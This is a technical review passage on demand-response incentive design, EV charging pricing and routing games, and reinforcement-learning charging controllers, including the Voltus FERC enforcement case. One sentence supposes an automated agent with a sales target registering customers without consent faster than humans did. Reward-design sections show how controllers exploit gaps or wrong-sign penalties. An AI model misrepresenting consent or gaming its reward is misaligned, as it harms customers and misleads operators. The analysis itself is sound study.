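The fifth step does most of the work. Suppose a customer adds one false kWh to the report. If the aggregator calls, the customer gains the reward r. If it doesn't, the customer has to use a kWh they don't want, at the retail price p, or pay a penalty that is no cheaper. With c for the chance of a call, the lie changes the customer's expected income by

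c × r − (1 − c) × p,

which is zero or negative as long as c ≤ p / (r + p). This is the threshold from the customer who inflates every ordinary day, now turned into a design rule. Reporting too little doesn't pay either, since the customer loses r on each missing kWh when called and gains nothing otherwise.

In an example with four customers, each can give up 5 kWh, and they value a kWh at 40, 60, 80 and 90 cents. The retail price is 15 cents, and the aggregator needs 10 kWh, so it selects the two customers with the lowest values. If either were absent, the 80-cent customer would take their place, so both earn 80 − 15 = 65 cents per kWh. Giving up a kWh costs the 60-cent customer only 60 − 15 = 45 cents, which leaves a profit of 20 cents. If that customer reported 85 cents, they would lose their place and this profit. If the 80-cent customer reported 50 cents to be selected, they would earn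 60 − 15 = 45 cents for giving up a kWh with a net value of 65 cents to them. As in the VCG mechanism, a customer's own report affects whether they are selected but not the price they are paid.

At a reward of 65 cents, the chance of a call must not exceed 15/80, or about 19%. At that limit, a false kWh earns nothing on average. If the aggregator called half the time, each false kWh would earn an average of 25 cents, and customers would report the largest baseline they could. If the chance of a call stays within the limit, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a best choice for each customer whatever the others report.

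To get honest reports, the aggregator must enrol many more customers than it needs for any one event. Muthirayan and colleagues work through a case in which values range evenly from $0.30 to $1.30, customers can give up 5 kWh each on average, and the aggregator needs 100 kWh in each of ten events. Only about 20 customers have to respond each time, but by their formula the aggregator must enrol at least 90. At $2 per enrolment, the mechanism costs $0.84 per kWh of reduction, compared with a theoretical minimum of about $0.71 for mechanisms of this type. A simpler version, in which customers report only their baselines and all get the same reward, costs $1.51 because the reward has to be high enough for the most demanding customer.

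### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that each kWh is worth the same to the customer until they have all they want, so anyone called gives up all their consumption. It also assumes that customers know their baseline exactly and don't know how the aggregator forms the groups, since a customer who knew could report a high value to get into a better-paid group. An appendix gives a more complicated version that works when customers know the grouping rule.

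The proof assumes that an unwanted kWh costs the customer the full retail price, and a flexible car breaks that assumption. A customer on a flat tariff whose car will be parked all night can report a plan to charge at 18:00. If the aggregator doesn't call, the customer charges then, pays no penalty and needs no more charging later. If the aggregator does call, the customer earns the reward and charges at 02:00, which was possible anyway. The false report costs the customer nothing, so the permitted chance of a call is zero. The report may not even be false, because a driver who doesn't care when the car charges has no true baseline at 18:00. A larger overnight discount helps because it makes charging at 18:00 relatively expensive, but a harsher penalty doesn't, because the customer never incurs it.

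Two later designs ask customers for less information. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) asks only for the baseline, because people may not know what a kWh is worth to them. It also allows consumption to vary with things like the weather. The operator again selects customers at random and penalises the others for deviating from their reported baselines in either direction. When consumption is uncertain, the design limits baseline inflation but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers expect home energy management software to estimate and report the baseline, which would spare customers the effort, but the agent making the report may be minimising the bill.

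Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018), in *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, have customers report their normal use, or baseline, and their use if called on to cut demand. Customers the aggregator doesn't call pay the retail price for their reported baseline or their actual use, whichever is larger. Those it calls earn a reward for going below the baseline and pay a penalty for missing the use they promised. Customers report their baselines truthfully only in the limit, as the chance of a call approaches zero, and an operator that needs reductions from the same street every evening can't call that rarely.

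An operator that pays for compliance with a capacity limit compares metered use with a fixed number, but an aggregator may be able to influence that number if it is based on past use. In SSEN's worked example of allocated capacity, the highest half-hour of demand in the previous year's data determined the company's allocation. If the operator applied that rule every year, an aggregator could run all its chargers together for one half-hour and get a looser limit for the next twelve months. A limit based on the transformer's spare capacity would be much harder to influence.

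### Capacity that wasn't there

Even a perfect baseline protects only against false measurements of a response. An aggregator can still sell reductions that it has no right or ability to deliver. Many programmes pay for capacity, which is a promise to reduce demand in an emergency. If no emergency comes, nobody finds out whether the aggregator could have kept that promise.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, dealt with such a case in January 2025. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) concerns Voltus, an aggregator, and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon. Between 2016 and 2020, Voltus sold capacity in the market of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US. The parties agreed that Voltus employees, at Dixon's direction or with his consent, registered some businesses that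 had never signed a contract and registered others for larger reductions than those businesses had agreed to make.

Voltus asked businesses for their electricity bills so it could estimate what they might earn. Bills from Ameren, an Illinois utility, included account numbers, which Voltus could use to download the other details that MISO required. Ameren asked users of its website to confirm that they had permission. MISO had told Voltus that it didn't need to supply evidence of a contract.

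In the auction for 2017/18, ten sites without a contract made up about 8% of the 226.9 MW that Voltus sold, or roughly 18 MW. Some businesses had told Voltus that they couldn't reduce their use at all. According to FERC, Dixon planned to cover the over-registered amounts with customers who signed up later. Voltus testified that it meant to replace the uncontracted sites or had reported them as unavailable. A contractor who handled the registrations, and who left in the spring of 2017, thought the plan went against the spirit of the rules and worried that Voltus would fall short if MISO called on all the capacity it had sold.

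In a settlement, Voltus agreed to give up $7,080,543 in revenue and pay a penalty of $10,919,457, a total of $18 million. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. Both accepted the facts as described but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. In October 2021, after the investigation had begun, MISO started requiring aggregators to upload the signature pages of their customer contracts. Checking for signatures would have caught the uncontracted sites at registration, but a better baseline would have made no difference to them. For customers registered above their agreed level, the equivalent check is to test how far they can actually reduce demand.

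FERC has also brought cases involving the demand response companies OhmConnect, Leapfrog and Ketchup Caddy. Its case against American Efficient concerns energy efficiency, which means lasting savings from better equipment rather than reductions made on request. American Efficient denies wrongdoing and is contesting the case, whereas Voltus settled. Efficiency payments also have a baseline problem, because paying for an efficient refrigerator saves no additional energy if the customer would have bought it anyway.

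These cases involve human conduct. At Voltus, people chose which customers to register and how much capacity to register for each. An automated agent with access to the registration system and a target for megawatts sold could do the same much faster, so the operator should get consent directly from the customer and not rely on the agent's statement that the customer has consented.

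## Directing vehicles to chargers and roads

An aggregator that schedules a parked car only decides when it charges. A driver who needs to charge during a journey must also choose a route and a station, and the length of the trip depends on how many other drivers choose the same ones. Drivers' choices also determine which part of the local grid supplies the power.

### What a charging stop costs

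Alizadeh, Wai and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Pricing to Manage Electric Vehicles in Coupled Power and Transportation Networks*, add up everything such a trip costs the driver:

v × (driving time + queueing time + charging time) + price × energy + tolls and plug-in fees,

where v is what an hour is worth to the driver. They treat a charging stop as one more stretch of road, which takes time and costs money but adds energy to the battery instead of using it. Software can then look for the cheapest trip much as a satnav looks for the quickest, provided it rules out routes on which the battery would run flat.

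Suppose a driver needs 30 kWh and values an hour at £10. A motorway station charges 60p per kWh and fills the car in 12 minutes, so the driver pays £18 and spends time worth £2, a total of £20. A station in town charges 45p per kWh, but its chargers are slower and the detour adds ten minutes. The driver would pay £13.50 there and spend 46 minutes, worth £7.67, for a total of £21.17. The driver therefore stays on the motorway unless the queue there is longer than seven minutes. Someone who values an hour at £5 would go into town.

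### A hundred cars and two stations

Now let 100 cars need a charge at the same time. The wait at station A is (number of cars)/100 hours, and the wait at station B is always one hour. Going to A is never worse than going to B, so all 100 drivers go to A and everyone waits an hour. If half of them went to B, the drivers at A would wait 30 minutes. With s for the share of cars at A, the average wait is

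s × s + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 − s + s²,

which is lowest at s = ½, where it comes to 0.75 hours.

The ratio of the selfish outcome to the best one is called the price of anarchy, and here it is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Some machines follow whatever objective their designer gives them, as the cars of a single fleet might. For such machines, Paccagnan shows how to choose objectives that make the worst case as good as possible in certain resource-sharing problems.

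Private drivers need a different incentive. A fee at A worth half an hour of waiting makes the two stations equally attractive when s + 0.5 = 1, which gives the even split. If everyone values an hour at £10, the fee is £5. As with a VCG payment, the fee matches the delay a driver causes others. With 50 cars at A, one more car adds a hundredth of an hour to the wait of each of the others, or about half an hour in total.

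The drivers are no better off, though. Those at A now lose time worth £5 and pay £5, while those at B still lose an hour worth £10. The 25 hours saved are worth £250, all of which goes to whoever collects the charge.

Congestion charges on roads rely on the same reasoning. When Stockholm tested a fee for driving into or out of the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. A driver with a nearly empty battery has fewer alternatives than a Stockholm commuter, so a congestion fee at a charging station might redirect fewer people.

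### When every car gets the same advice

The even split also requires drivers to make different choices. Suppose the 100 cars come every evening, the £5 charge is in place, and one navigation service advises all the drivers using the previous evening's waits. If A was empty yesterday, it looks better, so the service sends all 100 cars there, and they each wait an hour and pay £5. The next evening, because of that wait, the service sends everyone to B, and they wait an hour while A stands empty. The average wait is an hour again, as it was without the charge.

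The service could instead toss a coin for each car. The average wait would then be 0.7525 hours, nine seconds longer than with an exact split. Or the service could count the cars it has already sent to each station. Either way, the fee is useful because without it the drivers sent to B would do better by ignoring the advice.

Even two cars can delay each other at a charging station. *Resilient Charging Infrastructure via Decentralized Coordination of Electric Vehicles at Scale* (Qin, Sorici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two drivers who both see an empty station at 10:00. One arrives immediately and charges for half an hour. The other arrives at 10:10 and has to wait 20 minutes for a ten-minute charge.

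Their system, DECharge, has the cars' software agree on stations before the cars set off. Each car's software weighs two costs:

β × (driver's own discomfort) + (1 − β) × (imbalance of queues across all stations).

Discomfort combines the distance to a station with the queue the driver sees there. With a β of 1, a car chooses the station with the least discomfort, and lower values make it more likely to choose another. Over 40 rounds, the cars pass their choices up a tree of messages and receive the totals back, without revealing their locations. These agents are optimisers, although Qin and colleagues call the method "collective learning".

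A simulation of DECharge covered 91 Paris stations with three chargers each, half of them out of service, and took the timing of requests from South Korean charging records. Cars queued for about 20 seconds on average with DECharge, and about 18 minutes longer when every car chose selfishly.

Much of that gap probably comes from two features of the simulation. The selfish cars chose chargers using queue lengths measured at the start of each two-hour period, so they all acted on the same outdated information, like the drivers with one navigation service. The simulation also placed each car at a charging station. Cars using DECharge travelled about 280 metres on average, compared with 160 metres for selfish cars, so giving up the nearest charger barely lengthened their trips. In a real city the detours would be longer, and the model leaves out traffic jams.

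Qin and colleagues also report that DECharge still works well when 99% of cars are selfish, with waits only ten minutes longer, but the original wait was less than a minute, including the drive. They argue that selfish drivers have a natural reason to cooperate because each could save about 18 minutes. That figure compares a city where everyone cooperates with one where nobody does. A single driver chooses whether to cooperate while the others keep behaving as they did, and may do best by taking the nearest charger the others have left free.

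### How traffic moves electricity demand

Sending cars to another station also moves their electricity demand. If 50 cars charge at 50 kW each, they draw 2.5 MW, and sending them across town shifts that load to different cables and transformers. A power company can discourage charging in a strained area by raising the local price, but drivers respond by going elsewhere, which changes the demand that the price was based on.

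Now suppose the wait at each station is (number of cars)/100 hours, so each extra car adds 10p of waiting for every driver there. Each car needs 30 kWh, and the power company bases each station's price on the previous evening's demand, adding 0.5p per kWh for every car that charged there. On the first evening, 60 cars go to A and 40 to B. A full charge then costs £3 more at A on the second evening, so drivers avoid A until its queue is 30 cars shorter than B's. On the third evening B is more expensive, and A gets 45 more cars than B. The swings keep growing until all the cars go to one station. If the price rises by only 0.2p per kWh for each car, the gap shrinks from 20 cars to 12 and then to about 7.

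Adding chargers can make the swings worse. If both stations double in size, an extra car adds only 5p in waiting costs, and even the smaller price rise then makes the swings grow.

Alizadeh and colleagues warn that this kind of instability can occur when a power company assumes that its prices don't affect where drivers plug in. In their model, one non-profit operator sets road tolls and another sets local electricity prices. The two can reach the best combination of tolls and prices by exchanging a little information and adjusting their plans, while keeping their operating data private. If they don't cooperate, the power operator has to buy reserve generating capacity to cover demand it can't predict. The model holds travel and other electricity use constant over time, so it does not cover an evening rush.

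Public operators would have trouble applying this at the charger. Pan, Zhang and Xu (2025) point out in *Optimal Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging on Coupled Power-Transportation Network* that private companies own most public stations, so a public operator cannot set their prices or impose plug-in fees. Their own model, built for a profit-maximising company, estimates how many drivers a small price rise would send elsewhere once traffic and queues have adjusted, then changes prices in whichever direction raises profit. Its main advance is faster computation for large networks. It assumes that rivals' prices stay constant.

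*Stochastic Dynamic Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging with Heterogeneous User Behavior* (2026) does put a government authority in charge of prices. Drivers in that model choose with some randomness, because they misjudge costs or lack information. A typical formula of this kind gives the share of drivers who choose A as

e^(−θ × cost at A) / (e^(−θ × cost at A) + e^(−θ × cost at B)).

If θ is 1 per pound and A is £1 cheaper, 73% of drivers go to A. If software always picks the cheaper station for them, all of them go to A. A model fitted to human drivers could therefore underestimate herding once cars choose for their drivers.

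In *Agent-based Pricing Strategy for Fast-Charging Stations Considering Price Responsiveness of Electric Vehicles*, Lai, Tao and colleagues replace such a formula with learned controllers. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning to train software agents to choose routes and stations as drivers would, then search for the most profitable station prices given the local cost of electricity. This too is a simulation, so how well its prices would work in practice depends on how closely the trained agents match real drivers.

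### Owners who set prices

When station owners announce prices and drivers then respond, economists call the interaction a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. To solve it, one first works out how drivers would respond to each possible set of prices, then finds the prices that owners would choose given those responses.

In the original two-station example, suppose a private owner runs A and B remains free. If the fee f is measured in hours of waiting, a share 1 − f of drivers goes to A, and the owner's income is proportional to f × (1 − f). This is highest at f = ½, the same £5 charge a public planner would choose. The owner makes the efficient choice because the income from the fee equals the whole value of the time saved.

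Suppose instead that rival companies own the two stations, and the wait at each is (number of cars)/100 hours. Drivers would split evenly without fees, but each owner ends up charging £10 per car on top of its costs and earning £500. If one raises its fee to £11, it loses only five customers, because their departure shortens its queue and lengthens its rival's. It then earns 45 × £11 = £495. Cutting the fee to £9 also brings in £495. The fees move £1,000 from drivers to owners without shortening the queues.

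These owners also have little reason to expand. If A doubles its chargers, B cuts its fee to £6.67 to keep its customers, and A has to cut its own to £8.33. A then serves 56 cars instead of 50, but its income falls to £463, before the cost of the new chargers.

Zavvos, Gerding and Brede, in *A Comprehensive Game-Theoretic Model for Electric Vehicle Charging Station Competition*, studied a much fuller version. Investors first choose where to build, how many chargers to install and how powerful to make them. They then set fees, and drivers choose between the stations and another means of transport. The average queueing time is approximately

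(other cars at the station) / (2 × number of chargers) × charging time,

so 20 other cars, ten chargers and half-hour charges mean a wait of 30 minutes.

Prices reached about five times the cost of serving one more car, and better chargers did not necessarily help drivers. Zavvos and colleagues still found that outcomes were at least 92.85% as good as the best possible when they counted the benefits to drivers and investors together. Both results can hold because a payment from a driver to an investor doesn't change the total. Subsidies for buying chargers produced up to 14.3% more value than they cost, whereas subsidies for the stations' electricity had little effect and could harm drivers.

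Location also gives station owners some pricing power. Yuan, Huang and Zhang (2015), in *Competitive Charging Station Pricing for Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, modelled two stations along a single road and found that the better-placed one usually charges more. Location may matter less where stations are evenly spread. In the experiments reported in *A Stackelberg game model for EV charging markets* (2026), prices and waiting times influenced drivers' choices more than distance did. The paper also proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which, for any set of prices, every driver chooses a station at random using the same probabilities. *Modelling congestion and price competition in EV charging markets* (Wang, Zhang and Du, 2025) used data from Sydney's road network to show that a cheap station attracts cars until its queue cancels the saving.

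All these models need to account for other traffic. *Strategic Interactions in Multi-Level Stackelberg Games with Non-Follower Agents and Heterogeneous Leaders* (Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli, 2026) extends the game to drivers who never charge. A new company chooses where to build, all the companies set prices, and then drivers of electric and other cars choose their routes. Suppose a price cut at A attracts 50 electric cars, and 50 petrol cars then move to the road past B to avoid them. The road to A is no slower than before and the road to B is slower, so the cut attracts more customers than a model with fixed background traffic would predict.

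Their paper, from the AAMAS 2026 conference on autonomous agents, sets out this structure without numerical results. Aminikalibar (2026) states in *Learning-Based Policy Design for Resource Planning and Pricing*, a summary of her doctoral work, that leaving out other traffic distorts both prices and building plans, but she gives no figure for the error. She next plans to study companies and drivers that learn at the same time. Pricing software that learns could also keep prices high without any agreement between the owners.

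### Fleets that bid for chargers

A robotaxi company can direct all its own cars, but it doesn't know where its competitors are sending theirs. *Coordinating Competing Electric Vehicle Fleets* (Sund, Muires and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a charging company auction charger reservations a short time ahead. The fleets' software submits sealed bids for each location and time, the highest bids win, and each winner pays the highest losing bid.

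They tested this in a simulation with ride data from Chicago. Two fleets of 500 self-driving cars shared 90 chargers at nine locations, and a car went to charge when its battery fell below a set level.

| Arrangement | Service rate |
|---|---|
| Shared chargers, no coordination | 21.77% |
| Shared chargers, auction | 32.05% |
| Private chargers for each fleet, optimised dispatch | 32.23% |

The auction raised the service rate by almost half, nearly matching private chargers. Even with unlimited charging, the fleets could not have served everyone, because they had too few cars and some customers turned down the rides offered. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from bidding. An ordinary first-come, first-served booking system would also assure fleets that a reserved charger will be free, but Sund and colleagues did not test one.

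As in the hourly auction for parked cars, large fleets have a reason to hide some of their demand, because bidding for an extra charger can raise the price of all the chargers they win.

### Who pays with money and who with time

A fee for joining the shorter queue affects drivers differently when they value time differently. If half the drivers at the original two stations value an hour at £20 and half at £5, a £5 fee leads the first group to choose A and the second to choose B. The table gives each driver's average cost, including money and time.

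| Arrangement | Drivers at £20 an hour | Drivers at £5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | £20 | £5 |
| £5 charge at A, which the operator keeps | £15 | £5 |
| £5 charge at A, shared equally among all drivers | £12.50 | £2.50 |
| No charge, drivers take turns at A | £15 | £3.75 |

If the operator keeps the money, only drivers who can afford to skip the queue benefit. Sharing it among all drivers gives the best result both for them and for those who can't afford to skip, but a private station owner has no reason to share it. Taking turns also helps both groups without anyone paying, although a driver in a hurry may get the slow station.

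How much a driver will pay to save an hour depends on their income as well as their urgency. A care worker late for a shift might wait at B while a wealthier driver in no hurry pays for A. The model of Zavvos and colleagues can't represent this because all its drivers are identical.

Schemes without fees can also be unfair. DECharge recommends more distant stations to cars in crowded areas, so people who live or work there could regularly have to make detours. An operator could limit how often it sends the same car further away, but it would have to record the car's past detours, which would reveal some of the location data that DECharge keeps private.

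## Training and testing controllers that learn

Developers train a learned controller by letting it try actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting it so that actions with good results become more likely.

### When learning is worth its risks

The street with ten cars doesn't need a controller that learns, because a laptop can find the best schedule almost instantly. The schedule has 40 unknowns, one for each car in each slot.

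Learning is more attractive when the problem is hard to specify. *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact optimisation depends on an accurate model of the charging market, which is difficult to get because of privacy and uncertainty. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2025) links the growing use of reinforcement learning to grid constraints, renewable power, varied users and changing prices.

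Learning can also suit problems that are large or need fast decisions. Once trained, a controller only has to do a fixed series of multiplications, however complicated the problem it was trained on. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time EV Charging Coordination Under Grid Constraints*, Haider, Jin and colleagues point out that an optimiser has to solve its problem again whenever a station's priorities change. They trained several policies for different priorities and used a simple rule to switch between them as queues and grid capacity changed. Decisions took milliseconds, and in simulations based on real charging records, peak-hour queues were up to 25% shorter than with the methods used for comparison.

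Developers nearly always train these controllers in a simulator, which is itself a model, so the argument about poor models is weaker than it looks. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, has random arrivals, 20 charging points and formulas for the batteries. With learning, developers don't have to simplify the model until a solver can handle it, but the model still has to be accurate.

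*Deep RL-Based Operation of Clustered EV Charging Stations* (Tayefi, Bui and Hussain, 2026) compares learned controllers with an optimiser, which most such studies do not do. The researchers simulated a residential car park with solar panels and a shared 500 kWh battery. They trained controllers with two standard methods, SAC and TD3, to decide when the battery charged and discharged. The cars' demand was fixed.

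| Controller | Annual cost | Excess over optimiser | Time to train or solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | $68,588 | – | 1–2 minutes |
| Learned, SAC | $72,520 | 5.7% | About 3 hours |
| Learned, TD3 | $80,756 | 17.7% | About 7 hours |

The paper's text gives the SAC gap as 0.6%, but its cost figures give 5.7%. Part of the gap is probably because the optimiser appears to have been given data on the day's sunshine, prices and demand in advance. Even so, this site needs only one decision an hour, so a solver that takes two minutes is fast enough.

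### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, describes a charging site with four terms. The state is what the controller knows at a given moment, such as the time, the price, each car's battery level and its deadline. An action is a choice of charging power. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training looks for a policy with a high total of

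r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The simplest method, tabular Q-learning, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. It estimates the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the program updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)],

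where η is the size of the correction.

Suppose a car needs 7 kWh and has two slots left. Electricity costs 30p per kWh now and 10p in the last slot, and the reward subtracts £5 if the car leaves without its charge. Charging now gives a reward of −£2.10. Waiting gives an immediate reward of zero, but the best entry for the last slot is −£0.70. With η at one half and γ at 1, the entry for waiting goes from 0 to −£0.35, then −£0.53, and approaches −£0.70. The entry for charging now approaches −£2.10, so the policy settles on waiting. Without the £5 penalty, the best entry for the last slot would be zero, because not charging would cost nothing.

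A table soon becomes too large. If each of ten cars can need any whole number of kWh from 0 to 14, their charging needs alone have about 577 billion combinations. Modern methods therefore replace the table with neural networks. In the common actor-critic design, an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its long-run value.

### Several learners at one site

With several learners, the problem becomes a Markov game, which has a shared state, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the agents' actions together change the state, and a reward for each agent. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the cars choose their charging power, the station sets a price and the grid operator decides how much power to send.

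When several controllers learn at once, each one's environment includes the others, so it changes as they learn. Suppose two fleets share a transformer that can charge only one of them at a time, and each chooses an early or late slot every night. A fleet scores 1 if it has the slot to itself and 0 if both choose the same slot. At first, both charge late on nine nights out of ten. Early charging then scores 0.9 on average and late charging 0.1, so both fleets learn to charge early. Once both charge early on nine nights out of ten, early charging scores only 0.1 and late charging would score 0.9. Training has then produced the same kind of herding that a tariff can cause.

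Training the fleets together but running them separately reduces the problem. During training, each fleet's critic receives both fleets' actions. It learns that different slots score 1 and the same slot scores 0, which stays true however the fleets behave. If one fleet happens to charge early more often, the other's critic then rates late charging higher, and the two fleets can settle into using different slots. After training, the developers remove the critics and each actor runs on its own observations.

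MADDPG, the method that Zhang and colleagues use, works this way and assumes that somebody can train all the agents together. Competing companies are unlikely to share their data for this. A developer could simulate the rivals, but a fleet that has learned to charge early because its simulated rival charges late may end up charging at the same time as a real rival that also charges early.

Shared training also does little to address conflicting interests if the agents share one reward. Zhang and colleagues give the drivers, station and grid operator the same weighted total of their three scores, so they all learn to pursue the same goal. A designer therefore can't use their result to predict what happens when the station's owner trains its software for profit alone.

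### Rewards with something missing

A learned controller optimises the reward as written. Suppose a station's battery holds 100 kWh at 23:00 and each training day ends at midnight. Selling the energy now earns 8p per kWh, and replacing it for the morning rush costs 30p per kWh. If the reward puts no value on energy left at midnight, the best policy is to sell everything for £8, even though the station must pay £30 to replace it the next day. If the simulator also starts every day with a full battery, the results include the £8 gain but omit the £30 cost.

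One remedy is to credit leftover energy at what it would cost to replace. Another is to penalise the controller for missing a target, as Tayefi and colleagues propose with

λ × (final battery level − target level)²,

where the levels are fractions of a full battery. The strength λ matters. At an illustrative selling price of 20 cents per kWh, ending the day a fraction d below the target earns 100d dollars from a 500 kWh battery and costs λd². The most profitable shortfall is 50/λ. With λ at 1,000, that is five percentage points, so the controller does best by ending every day 25 kWh short. A fixed requirement would avoid this.

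The state also has to contain enough information. Their controller receives the battery level, two prices, solar output, the cars' demand and its last action, but not the time. It has to infer from prices and solar output that the day is about to end. On the days they show, the battery still returned to its starting level.

Zhang and colleagues publish a reward function with a weak penalty for undercharging. The penalty is the missing fraction of the battery multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, so a car that leaves half a battery short incurs a penalty of at most 0.5. With a 100 kWh battery, the missing 50 kWh would have cost the driver $1.75 at $35 per MWh, a price within the simulated range. If both numbers are in dollars, the drivers' part of the reward is higher when the car leaves without the energy. Cars in the simulation still came within 3.7 percentage points of their targets on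 average, probably because each charger had a minimum power of at least 7.2 kW and the combined reward also counted the station's sales.

A penalty with the wrong sign can do more damage than a weak one. *Collaborative Stability and Benefit Optimization of V2G* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes range anxiety, a driver's worry about a low battery, as a penalty, but in the printed formula it increases the reward. This is probably a misprint, since the simulated cars kept enough charge for their trips, but training a controller on the printed formula would reward low batteries. A quick check before training is to calculate the reward by hand for a few terrible schedules, such as charging no cars or emptying every battery.

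### Three ways to enforce a limit

The most common way to keep a controller within a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it exceeds the limit. Suppose moving 1 kWh into a cheap slot saves 24p, and the reward falls by 40p for each kWh above the transformer's limit. If the move causes an overload one night in three, the average penalty is about 13p, so the policy with the highest expected reward still makes the move. A larger penalty discourages this but can make training erratic. It also doesn't guarantee that the controller will stay within the limit, because the controller may still overload the transformer in conditions it didn't encounter in training.

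Averaging can also weaken a penalty. Tang and colleagues penalise voltages more than 5% from normal, but they average the penalty across the network. A voltage 6% from normal at one bus, or connection point, gives a penalty of 0.025, which falls to about 0.002 when averaged over 14 buses.

A constrained objective states the limit separately:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected overload ≤ d.

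The usual training method raises the penalty when the average overload exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the average is below d, so nobody has to guess its size. If training finds a policy that satisfies the constraint, and the real site behaves like the simulator, the limit holds on average but not necessarily every night. An average limit of 1 kWh of overload a night allows 30 kWh on one night a month if the other nights have none. Tang and colleagues considered constrained methods but chose a single reward because it was simpler.

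The third method corrects each action before it reaches the chargers. If the controller proposes powers y₁ to y₁₀ for the ten cars, a small optimiser finds the permitted powers x₁ to x₁₀ that minimise

(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₀ − y₁₀)².

In slot 1 the transformer has 30 kW of spare capacity. If the controller proposes 7 kW for every car, the correction reduces each to 3 kW. The correction keeps the transformer within its limit at every step, provided that the spare capacity figure is right and the chargers apply the corrected rates.

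But correcting one step at a time can make a later deadline impossible to meet. If four of the cars leave after slot 2, they get 3 kWh each in slot 1 and at most 7 kWh each in slot 2, which leaves each of them 4 kWh short. The correction must allow only actions that leave every car able to finish on time. In slot 1, that means 7 kW for each of the four and 2 kW shared among the other six. The guarantee now also depends on true deadlines and a safe upper estimate of the homes' demand. If a fifth car arrives with the same deadline, the five need 35 kW and no action can meet every limit. The designer must decide in advance which limit to relax, and it should normally be a driver's deadline rather than the transformer's limit.

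Real designs mix these methods. Tayefi and colleagues cap the change in battery power between steps at 50 kW, so that limit always holds in their simulation. For a battery level outside the permitted range, they only apply a penalty, which is the same however large the breach. Tang and colleagues express each action as a share of the charger's capacity, so a car can't exceed it. Voltage limits are harder to guarantee because voltage depends on what everyone else on the network is doing, which a single charger can't check. Guaranteeing them would take a model of the network, so a learning controller still needs a trusted model for safety, but that model can leave out drivers' preferences and future prices.

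### Three simulated systems

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to help train their three-party system. It read descriptions of the station's 118 state features and picked the five most useful for each party. It also set the weights on the three parties' scores, and could revise them every 100 training days if one party's score exceeded the other two combined. After training, the learned controllers ran alone, so the language model never chose a charging power.

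The simulated station handled more than 200 cars a day and used a year of electricity prices and solar data from the eastern US. The controllers trained on the first 20 days of each month and were tested on the rest. The researchers combined profit, grid strain and three measures of service to drivers into an index with a maximum of 3. Their system scored 2.20, and a plain learned controller scored 1.70. Training took 41 minutes instead of 150.

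The evidence that the language model helped is mixed. A version that used a conventional statistical method to choose features but kept the language model's weights scored 2.13, well within the spread of the results. A version with the language model's weights and all 118 features scored 1.57, lower than the plain controller. Using a few good features seems to matter more than whether the language model or the statistical method chooses them.

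The index also hides a lot of bad service, as their tests at larger scale show:

| Cars a day | Stations | Average shortfall at departure (percentage points) | Average queue (cars) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200+ | 1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.20 |
| 400+ | 1 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 1.92 |
| 1,200+ | 5 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 2.21 |

The last row has the best index, although cars leave with three times the shortfall of the first.

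*Context-Aware Agentic Power Resources Optimisation in EV using Smart2Charge App* (Sharif and Seker, 2025) presents Smart2Charge, a learned system for 250 simulated cars and 45 stations. The system uses 20 kinds of information, including weather, traffic and prices, and weighs the interests of drivers, fleets, stations, grid operators and the environment. It reached 92% "coordination success", compared with 82% for the best of five other learned controllers, and cut costs by 10%, compared with 7%. Coordination success measures how often the agents reach agreement, not whether drivers got enough charge.

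The claimed real-world validation uses 441,077 past charging transactions, not a deployment. The preprint places the 13 stations in China, but *Context-Aware Multi-Agent Coordination Framework for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Charging Optimization* (Sharif, Seker and Javed, 2026), the journal version, places them in Wuppertal, Germany, and dates the records to 2022 and 2023. The journal version also reports reliable performance during Covid disruption in 2020, which those records can't cover. Both versions present a net present cost of −$122,962 as evidence of commercial viability, but their introductions attribute that figure to an earlier paper. These contradictions make the headline results hard to rely on.

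Tang and colleagues studied voltage control on a grid where cars could send power back. Their main test simulated a grid with 14 connection points (buses) and three drivers with different commutes. Every three minutes, learned controllers set the output of the cars, batteries, and solar and wind equipment. Each car trained on its own data and sent only its neural network's parameters to the distribution operator, which averaged them. This protects drivers' travel records better than pooling the raw data.

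The controllers were trained on 33 months of data and tested on the next three. In the test results shown, they kept voltages within the safe range, while two of the three other learned methods had large voltage swings during the afternoon peak. Drivers earned 15–25% more than under the next-best method, with a peak of about ¥12 a day against ¥9. Controlling both the cars and the grid equipment worked better than controlling either alone. The earnings are best read as illustrative, because the supply data came from Belgium and the prices from the Chinese province of Anhui, whereas prices in a real market would move with the local wind and sun.

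### Tests before a learned controller runs real chargers

- Compare it with a strong optimiser. The fair rival is model predictive control with the same forecasts, and the best schedule with hindsight shows how much room for improvement remains. The three multi-agent systems above were compared only with other learned controllers, so beating the baselines doesn't show that learning was needed.

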